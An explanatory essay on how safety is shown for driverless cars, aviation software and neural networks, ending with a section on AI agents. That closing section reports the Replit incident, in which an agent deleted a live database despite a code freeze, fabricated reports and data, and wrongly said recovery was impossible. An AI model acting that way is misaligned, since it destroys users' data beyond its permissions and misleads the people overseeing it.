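Britain chose a stricter standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must write safety principles that aim to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains. The transport safety council PACTS (2024) called this a high bar. A car that was safer than the average driver only because the average includes drunk drivers would fail. The government consulted on ten draft principles until 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. "Careful and competent" is hard to express as a crash rate, though, because nobody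 records how many miles careful drivers cover.

Waymo and much of the industry use a third standard, the "absence of unreasonable risk". It can be stricter than a comparison with human drivers, since even a small remaining risk may be unreasonable if the repair is cheap, but it can also be looser, depending on who judges what is reasonable. UN and EU rules use the same definition of safety but take human driving as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), so in practice the standards overlap.

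The public may want more than any of these. Koopman and Widen cite 2018 research by Liu and others, which found that people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

### Why 275 million miles

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research institute RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as people. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The rule of three applies here with miles as the trials, so n miles without a death show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below about 3/n. Setting 3/n equal to the human rate gives

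n ≈ 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover roughly 275 million miles. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing the first 275 million miles without a death. To estimate a fatality rate near the human one to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

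The required mileage also depends on the human death rate used as the baseline. Koopman and Widen use a later US rate of one death per 74 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 222 million miles. They give the British rate as one per 192 million, which raises it to 575 million. A baseline of sober drivers would also be harder to beat. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers drive only a small share of all miles, the rate without those crashes is about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would need about 466 million miles to show that it matches that rate.

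One objection is that the calculation treats a driverless car as a complete unknown. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, written on a mailing list, a safety researcher argued that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so the miles driven add to confidence people already have. This is more realistic, but the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to come from something other than miles driven.

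### Stand-ins for fatal crashes

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to demonstrate safety. One is to count less severe crashes. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches their injury rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. But the relationship between injuries and deaths may differ between people and software. Many deaths in crashes with human drivers involve speeding or drinking, which software can avoid. However, Koopman and Widen point out that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew the update, and years of data on minor collisions would not reveal that risk.

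Simulation lets a company study fatal crashes without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed human drivers' fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful for studying the kinds of fatal crashes people have, but they can't reveal a kind that only software would cause, because no human crash record contains one.

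Testers can also stage difficult situations on a closed track. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and at the University of Michigan's track. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 332 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. Very little testing is needed to reject a system that performs this badly. A system that demonstrated all 14 skills would still need other evidence, because the roads contain situations that no tester has thought of.

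### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a 2025 paper by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo, describes the company's method. Six of the method's twelve criteria mainly concern how the car drives. In collision avoidance tests, other road users create a conflict and Waymo scores the software against a behavioural benchmark, such as a model of an unimpaired driver watching the danger. Waymo also uses real crashes and simulations of how near misses might have ended to predict how many collisions of each severity the software will have per million miles, and compares the result with a human benchmark. The other driving criteria cover traffic rules, people on foot or on two wheels, situations with a high potential for injury, and cars that stop where they block traffic.

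The remaining six deal with engineering and operations. Staff analyse hazards, look for weaknesses that hackers could exploit, and check the system against its written requirements. They judge each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, track unresolved risks, and monitor the cars in service.

People at Waymo weigh the results together instead of combining them into one score because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet add up risks from so many sources. The expert in charge of each method writes a report, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion automatically outranks the others, though a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

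The Safety Board also decides how widely to use the new software. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, release the software to a few cars first, and cap the fleet's mileage to limit the harm from a mistake. If the evidence shows only that the rate is no higher than 3 deaths per 100 million miles, a cap of 5 million miles keeps expected deaths to at most 0.15, and the company can monitor the cars over those miles before it raises the cap.

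Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, as IDx did for its eye-screening trial, which makes it harder to move a target after a disappointing result. But IDx published its targets, while Favarò and colleagues don't give Waymo's, saying that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict a test a release passed. A separate team documents and challenges the process, but its members also work for Waymo. NIST advises keeping the decision independent of financial stakes, which is hard when everyone with a vote depends on Waymo.

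### The crash record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of people driving in the same areas. The table gives the number of crashes expected from average human drivers over the same distance and the number Waymo had, regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are approximate and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

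| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
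| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Most reasonable doubts about the comparison would not erase reductions this large. The smallest is for rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Koopman and Widen note that a car braking for no visible reason can cause such a crash without being legally at fault, though companies often blame the driver behind. Waymo is therefore right to count every crash.

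Waymo's researchers described the methods in peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which covered 56.7 million miles. They took data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human drivers' injury-crash rate because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

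The choice of place matters more. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix. These percentages differ mostly because the human benchmark does, so a national average would have been a poor baseline for either city.

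Waymo compares its cars with all drivers to measure their effect on roads as they are now. Human drivers in new cars are a tougher comparison, since they also benefit from features such as automatic braking. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a study that used this baseline for insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people in the newest cars and 92% fewer than drivers overall. There is no mileage figure for careful drivers, but if their injury crash rate were half the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

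None of this yet supports a claim about deaths, and Waymo says so. Its 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. Waymo's page combines deaths with serious injuries, and that category contains about three crashes. If none of them was fatal, the upper confidence bound would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and if all three were, it would be about 2.9. Both are above the national rate of 1.09. That rate isn't a precise benchmark for city streets either, and the miles come from many versions of the software. The serious-injury figure is good indirect evidence that the cars also kill fewer people, though it may be slightly too low, because Waymo can't classify a crash until it has the police report.

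Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Though the record is strong evidence about safety on those roads, it is weak evidence about safety on a snowy mountain pass.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, attributes the error to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses, and after the release the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and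 moved it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. A week later Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

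Crash statistics could not have revealed this fault, because it caused no crashes. Even if it had injured children, it would not have stood out in the average. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, so they covered roughly 14 million miles during the seven weeks in which they received the 12 citations. If every one of those 12 incidents had injured a child, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would have risen from about 0.7 to 1.5 per million miles, still less than half the human rate of 3.77. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company's claim, made as it announced the recall, that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, which was true despite the fault.

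A better measure is the share of stopped school buses that a car passes illegally. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that engineers distinguish the average risk a system poses to society from the risk it poses in one kind of situation. Waymo's criteria already include success rates per encounter for the most important traffic rules. But the company has not published how many stopped buses its cars encountered, so nobody outside can calculate the rate. The fault also shows why past miles are weak evidence of how a new release will perform. The August update introduced the same fault across the whole fleet within weeks, whereas thousands of human drivers would be unlikely to start making the same mistake at once.

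The choice of human baseline matters here too. People often pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often before it decided on the recall. On 12 January 2026, after the recall, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary findings of US accident investigators, the car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car did nothing unusual compared with the average driver on that street, but a careful and competent driver would have waited. The software had been right to stop, but escalating to a person helps only if that person answers correctly.

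### What regulators found next

By late January 2026, the Austin district had documented 23 incidents, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry on 23 January. On the same day, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA began a separate investigation into that crash.

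In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the software update had solved the school-bus problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the update achieved nothing, because the fault had existed for only about two months before the update, incidents had much longer to accumulate afterwards, and Waymo was driving more miles each week. Only the rate of incidents per bus encountered could show whether the update worked. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

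At the end of that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two more faults. Its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The published crash comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, so it gives no reassurance about the freeway fault.

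Waymo's good results don't show how safe its competitors are, and those companies have shorter or less open records. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, much earlier than the human fatality rate would predict, and Cruise suspended its service after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Amazon's Zoox recalled its software after a crash in Las Vegas, according to a May 2025 news report cited in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) examines every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA, but it compares only the mix of crash types. Without each company's mileage, it can't show whether that company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

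### Whether waiting costs lives

Waymo argues that people will die if driverless cars are held back until they are nearly perfect. It cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving, or about 300 billion miles a year. At the 2013 death rate, about 3,270 people die over that distance. Cars 10% safer would save about 327 lives a year, so holding them back for ten years would mean about 3,270 more deaths. Waiting would have no benefit if the cars improved just as fast on the road as on the test track.

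The argument for early release assumes that we know the cars are safer. By Kalra and Paddock's method, showing that a fleet has 10% fewer deaths than people would take about 22 billion miles, or roughly a century of driving at the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in 2026. For decades, it would be hard to distinguish that fleet from one 10% more dangerous than people, which would cause as many extra deaths as the safer one prevented. The case for early release is much stronger when the margin is large. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths, there would be about a 75% chance of showing that it was safer than people within 435 million miles, a distance Waymo could reach in 2027.

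Koopman and Widen agree that driverless cars must reduce total harm, but they don't think that is enough. They ask readers to imagine that road deaths fall by half and every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would call that acceptable, partly because the risk would have moved to a vulnerable group and the company could have prevented it. They also point out that courts judge a driver on the case at hand. Someone who has saved a thousand lives does not receive "a coupon for one free homicide", and Koopman and Widen see no reason why a company should.

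Someone who judges the cars by their average safety could reply that the families of the people saved would disagree, and that those people are just as real even though nobody can name them. That reply would be hard to answer if the only choice were between running the whole fleet with its fault and having no fleet. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and grounding them would give up that benefit.

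But operators rarely face that choice. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving only while children were travelling to and from school, and Education Week reports that the district had to repeat the request in January. Austin accounts for about 8% of Waymo's miles. If a fifth of its driving there fell within those hours, the pause would remove about 62,000 miles a week. At the local human rate of 0.17 serious-injury crashes per million miles, having people drive those miles instead would cause about one extra such crash every two years. The pause needed to last only until Waymo had shown that the repair worked, so it would probably have caused almost no extra injuries.

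The danger to children may also have been small, since the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. With both risks small and one unmeasured, the average offers little guidance, but traffic law has a clear rule. Waymo could have kept its cars on the road everywhere else, set a separate limit on illegal passes, and paused service during school hours whenever the fleet exceeded that limit.

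## Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion limit

Aviation regulators publish their safety targets, unlike Waymo. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects the manufacturer of an airliner to show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly an aircraft long enough to check this, so engineers rely on arguments about the design. Those arguments are hard to make for a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than instructions written by a person.

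### Four classes of failure

The US regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" but doesn't state the one-in-a-billion limit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains what the agency accepts as evidence, and uses the same classes and probabilities as the European guidance.

| Class | Effect of the failure | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
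| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or death or serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

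Each limit applies to one "failure condition", such as the loss of every display in the cockpit, whatever the cause. The risk is averaged over the hours of a flight, which could hide a danger that lasts only a few minutes. Suppose an automatic landing system fails catastrophically once in 100 million landings. If each flight lasts ten hours, that averages one failure per billion hours, just within the limit. But FAA guidance treats the risk per landing as if it were the risk per hour, so the system is ten times over the limit.

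The one-in-a-billion limit comes from Concorde. British regulators wanted catastrophic failures of all the aircraft's systems combined to occur no more than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of the total, which is one failure in a billion hours. Suppose an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours before they retire. A single failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 6% chance of occurring in that fleet, but 100 of them would cause about six accidents.

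### A looser limit for small aircraft

The FAA permits catastrophic failures a thousand times more often in the simplest light aircraft than in an airliner. Its *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), still in force, divides small aircraft into four classes and assigns each a software level, from A (the strictest development rules) to D.

| Typical aircraft | Permitted probability of a catastrophic failure, per flight hour | Software level for the main system |
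|---|---|---|
| One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb (2,700 kg) | 1 in 1 million | C |
| Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 1 in 10 million | C |
| Over 6,000 lb | 1 in 100 million | B |
| Small commuter airliners | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The FAA derived the loosest limit from the accident record. Single-engine aircraft under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in poor visibility, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 100,000 hours. The agency divided that rate among an assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions.

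If past accidents are the baseline, a new light aircraft only has to be about as safe as the old ones. A stricter standard might not make flying much safer. If systems cause a tenth of fatal accidents, even perfect systems would prevent only a tenth of them, and expensive certification could keep pilots from replacing old instruments with better ones. A lower standard is also easier to justify for light aircraft because the people aboard have usually chosen to fly with that pilot, while airline passengers expect somebody else to have checked the risk.

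The limit depends on more than an aircraft's size. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

### Why flight testing can't show it

By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure to show that one failure condition meets the airliner limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. The FAA tells makers of small aircraft not to apply probabilities to certification flights, because the sample is too small. Engineers must instead find and correct the cause of each failure during the tests.

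Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made the same point about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. A program that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

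They also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating from how quickly failures became rarer. In one experimental program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Computing is much cheaper now. A company could run a million copies of a program in simulation and complete 3 billion hours of testing in about four months. But a simulator contains only the conditions its builders thought to include, and a failure that has survived years of engineering is likely to come from a condition they didn't think of. A person or another program would also have to judge whether each output was right.

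### Redundancy in place of measurement

The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Designers therefore duplicate important equipment, which also makes the probabilities easier to establish. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers and the hardware of each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. To show that one computer fails no more than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 computers on a test bench would accumulate in about four months. Engineers can therefore test each computer separately instead of measuring the failure rate of the pair directly, which isn't feasible.

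This result holds only if the two computers fail independently. If 1% of failures come from something they share, such as a power supply, they will fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the allowed rate. Engineers look for shared causes by examining what is in each part of the aircraft, what a fire or burst tyre could damage, and what mistakes in design or maintenance could affect both computers. They also draw fault trees, diagrams that start from a disaster and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

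A backup may also have failed already without anyone noticing. If it fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours, there is up to a 1% chance that it isn't working when the crew needs it. The chance of losing both computers then rises to as much as one in 10 million per hour. Checking the backup every ten hours would bring that chance back to one in a billion. The FAA prefers automatic monitoring to such checks where practical.

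Redundancy works much less well against software errors. Software doesn't wear out, so any fault is there from the start, and two copies of the same program will fail in the same way at the same moment. Engineers have tried having separate teams write different versions and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system of three versions, each running once a second and failing once in a million runs, would fail about once in 100 million hours if the versions failed independently. If they did not, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours.

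Separate teams do make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Even a better result would not show that joint failures are rare enough for aircraft. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

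In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood develop a way to combine two channels without estimating how often they fail together. They build on an approach in which the second channel is so simple that it may contain no faults. If the first channel fails in one use in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the second has any fault, the two fail together in at most one use in a million. The 1% is still an expert's judgement, but such a judgement is easier to defend for a short, simple program than for a large one.

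Regulators control how people develop most complex software. The more severe the effect of a malfunction, the stricter the rules. Engineers must write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the code against the requirements. At level A, the strictest level, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. These steps don't produce a failure rate, so the safety case for a level A program depends on the process having removed the dangerous mistakes.

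### Where a neural network doesn't fit

A conventional program can warn pilots when they are descending too fast near the ground. A requirement specifies the height and rate of descent, a few lines of code compare the measurements with those figures, and an inspector can check the code. If a neural network learns from recorded flights to give the same warning, its behaviour comes from thousands of numbers adjusted during training, and no particular group of them carries out the requirement.

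A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, has worked on this problem since 2019. In SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee examined why engineers can't reliably use the existing standards for AI. According to the committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), people can't directly understand the design of a trained model or trace its details back to the functions the aircraft needs. The usual check that tests have exercised all the code also loses most of its value, because a single input may run nearly every line of a network's code without showing how the network will treat the next input.

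The training data is part of the design too. EASA (2026) warns that a model may be sensitive to poor data or to a change in operating conditions. If the recorded flights include few landings on snow, the network may do badly on snow even though its code has no bugs. Adding a second network may not help, because if it is trained on the same flights, it will probably be weak on snow too.

More test data wouldn't bring the demonstrated error rate close to the catastrophic limit either. A test on a million independent images with no errors would show an error rate below about 3 in a million per image. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so that rate would still allow about one error every nine hours. Many of those errors would be harmless, and other equipment might correct them, but engineers would have to show both separately.

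### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers calculated in advance what a drone should do in a very large number of encounters with another aircraft and stored the answers in a table. For each encounter, the table scores five options: a gentle or sharp left turn, a gentle or sharp right turn, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The table took up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware.

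Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proposed replacing the table with neural networks trained to imitate it. A prototype used 45 small networks and needed only a few megabytes. It chooses a network based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft would reach the same height. That network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores the five options. This is an unusually favourable case for a neural network, because the table provides a right answer to compare it with.

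The comparison can cover every entry in the table but not the infinitely many positions between entries. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by proving statements about whole regions of possible inputs. Each unit in these networks outputs the larger of zero and the value it has calculated, so for any given pattern of which units output zero, the network is a set of linear equations. Each network has 300 such units, which makes too many patterns to check one by one. The Reluplex program instead searches for an input that breaks a given rule, and splits the problem into a unit's two cases only when it has to. If it rules out every case, no such input exists.

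The researchers checked ten rules. For example, they proved that one of the networks always advises a sharp right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, within the range they examined. They also proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges. No amount of sampling could prove either result. For some rules the program ran out of time, and for others it found inputs for which a network broke the rule, which engineers can use to correct the network.

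A proof of this kind covers only the rule that somebody wrote down. It also covers only a single piece of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a series of pieces, and each one changes the aircraft's positions before the next. Bak and Tran (2022) studied the whole sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They found starting positions from which a drone collided with another aircraft, even when they assumed that the sensors were perfect, the drone turned as soon as it got the advice, and the other aircraft flew straight.

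So a network could obey every rule that the researchers had proved and still steer a drone into another aircraft. Proofs about the full encounter are better evidence, but they may not hold when sensors are noisy or other pilots turn. The Reluplex program also rounded numbers in its calculations, which can in principle invalidate a proof. One cautious design would use a network only where a proof shows that it agrees closely enough with the table, and use the table everywhere else. The drone would then need more memory, but the network's advice could differ from the table's only by a small, known amount.

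### What regulators allow in 2026

The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing the first joint standard for machine learning in aviation, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The 2025 draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Engineers may use it only for software up to level C, which in an airliner means functions whose failure would be major at worst, not hazardous or catastrophic.

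This is a sensible place to stop, because beyond roughly this point it would take too long to measure whether a system meets the limit. The limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 hours. If a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, went about a year without such a failure, that would be enough to show that the system meets it. For a hazardous failure, the same fleet would need a century.

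The FAA's guidance accepts level C software in the smallest light aircraft even where a failure would be catastrophic. Together with the cap, this guidance could allow a neural network to do a job in a single-engine aircraft that it could not do in an airliner, although the FAA would still have to approve it.

The committee had planned to publish in June 2026, but the first SAE ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, should follow in mid-2027.

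EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They respond to the EU's AI Act by setting general standards for trustworthy AI in systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation. Meanwhile, manufacturers can seek approval case by case, because EASA already applies its earlier guidance to some certification projects through special conditions.

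EASA also sorts AI by how much a person is involved. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it acts under a person's oversight, and at level 3 it works with little or no human intervention in real time. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that covers level 3 for the first time. These levels don't measure how severe a failure would be, since a level 1 system that only advises the pilot could still contribute to a crash if its advice is wrong and the pilot believes it.

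The systems closest to use have modest roles. Finalists in a competition at an EASA conference in September included a program that helps pilots compare options and one that helps engineers with certification paperwork. EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently check its output. If they rely on it without such a check, the tool should meet requirements that match the risk.

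In a 2024 roadmap, the FAA favoured starting with lower-risk uses and distinguished systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning. An airliner with a neural network on board must meet the same rule on catastrophic failures as any other airliner.

Some of the difficulty is scientific, so regulators cannot remove it by writing a rule. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) assesses the state of the field and proposes a research agenda, though the committee's assignment ruled out recommendations. The committee had to consider basic questions, including what it means for a machine-learning system to be correct and how a system can meet a reliability requirement when nobody can see how its model works. It also had to consider whether monitoring during operation could detect an unsafe condition in time for the system or a person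 to respond safely.

### Is one in a billion false precision?

Perhaps engineers shouldn't claim a failure rate of one in a billion hours if nobody can measure it. Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that they can scientifically justify claiming only relatively modest reliability for software. Ladkin (2005) thinks they should give up claims of extremely low dangerous-failure rates that they can't demonstrate. Butler and Finelli saw two options, to relax the requirement or to stop trying to show by experiment that it is met, and liked neither.

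Aviation engineers reply that the number is a design tool, not a forecast. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals and apply only to hazards suited to statistical analysis, such as worn-out parts. It accepts a calculated result up to three times the catastrophic limit, because data on component failures is rarely precise. Meeting the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The agency has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

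This is a good answer for hardware. A designer who has to reach a failure rate of one in a billion can't rely on a single part and must add a second safeguard, which makes the aircraft safer even if the true rate turns out to be one in 200 million. The service record supports the method as a whole, but we can't tell from it how much the numerical limit contributes.

The one-in-a-billion limit offers less protection when a safety assessment rests on a mistaken assumption. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and had rated the failure as less than catastrophic, so the software never had to meet that limit. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document such failures and pilots' response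 times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance does so. The FAA still doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on pilots' mistakes.

A neural network adds more assumptions of this kind, about whether the training data resembles future flights and whether pilots will notice a wrong answer. An engineer could assign each assumption a probability and multiply them until the product fell below one in a billion, but Littlewood's objection would then apply in full. The draft standard avoids this by excluding neural networks from functions that would require such a number.

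## AI agents that act on accounts, files and databases

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It may send emails, edit files, move money or run commands on a database. The draft aviation standard keeps neural networks out of functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, but companies that use agents usually have to decide for themselves which jobs are too dangerous. Researchers can now measure several kinds of reliability that a success rate doesn't measure. Their tests are still much too small to show that the worst errors are rare enough, so operators have to limit those errors mainly by restricting what an agent can do.

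### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software on request. He had frozen all changes and told the agent to show him every proposed change first. The agent still deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). SFist (2025) reports that, by Lemkin's account, the agent also fabricated reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible.

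Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back. The Stack notes that Replit's quick-start guide had already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

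Lemkin was the operator, but Replit controlled what the agent could reach. Masad described an agent "in development" deleting data from the production database, which means an agent working on an unfinished app could change live records. Lemkin plainly had no tolerance for that error, but his freeze existed only as an instruction in the text the agent was working from, and nothing blocked a command that broke it.

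### What a success rate leaves out

Developers usually test an agent on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, and report the share it completes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One sometimes misnames a folder or puts a file in the wrong place, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. An office would have good reason to treat the two agents differently, despite their identical success rates.

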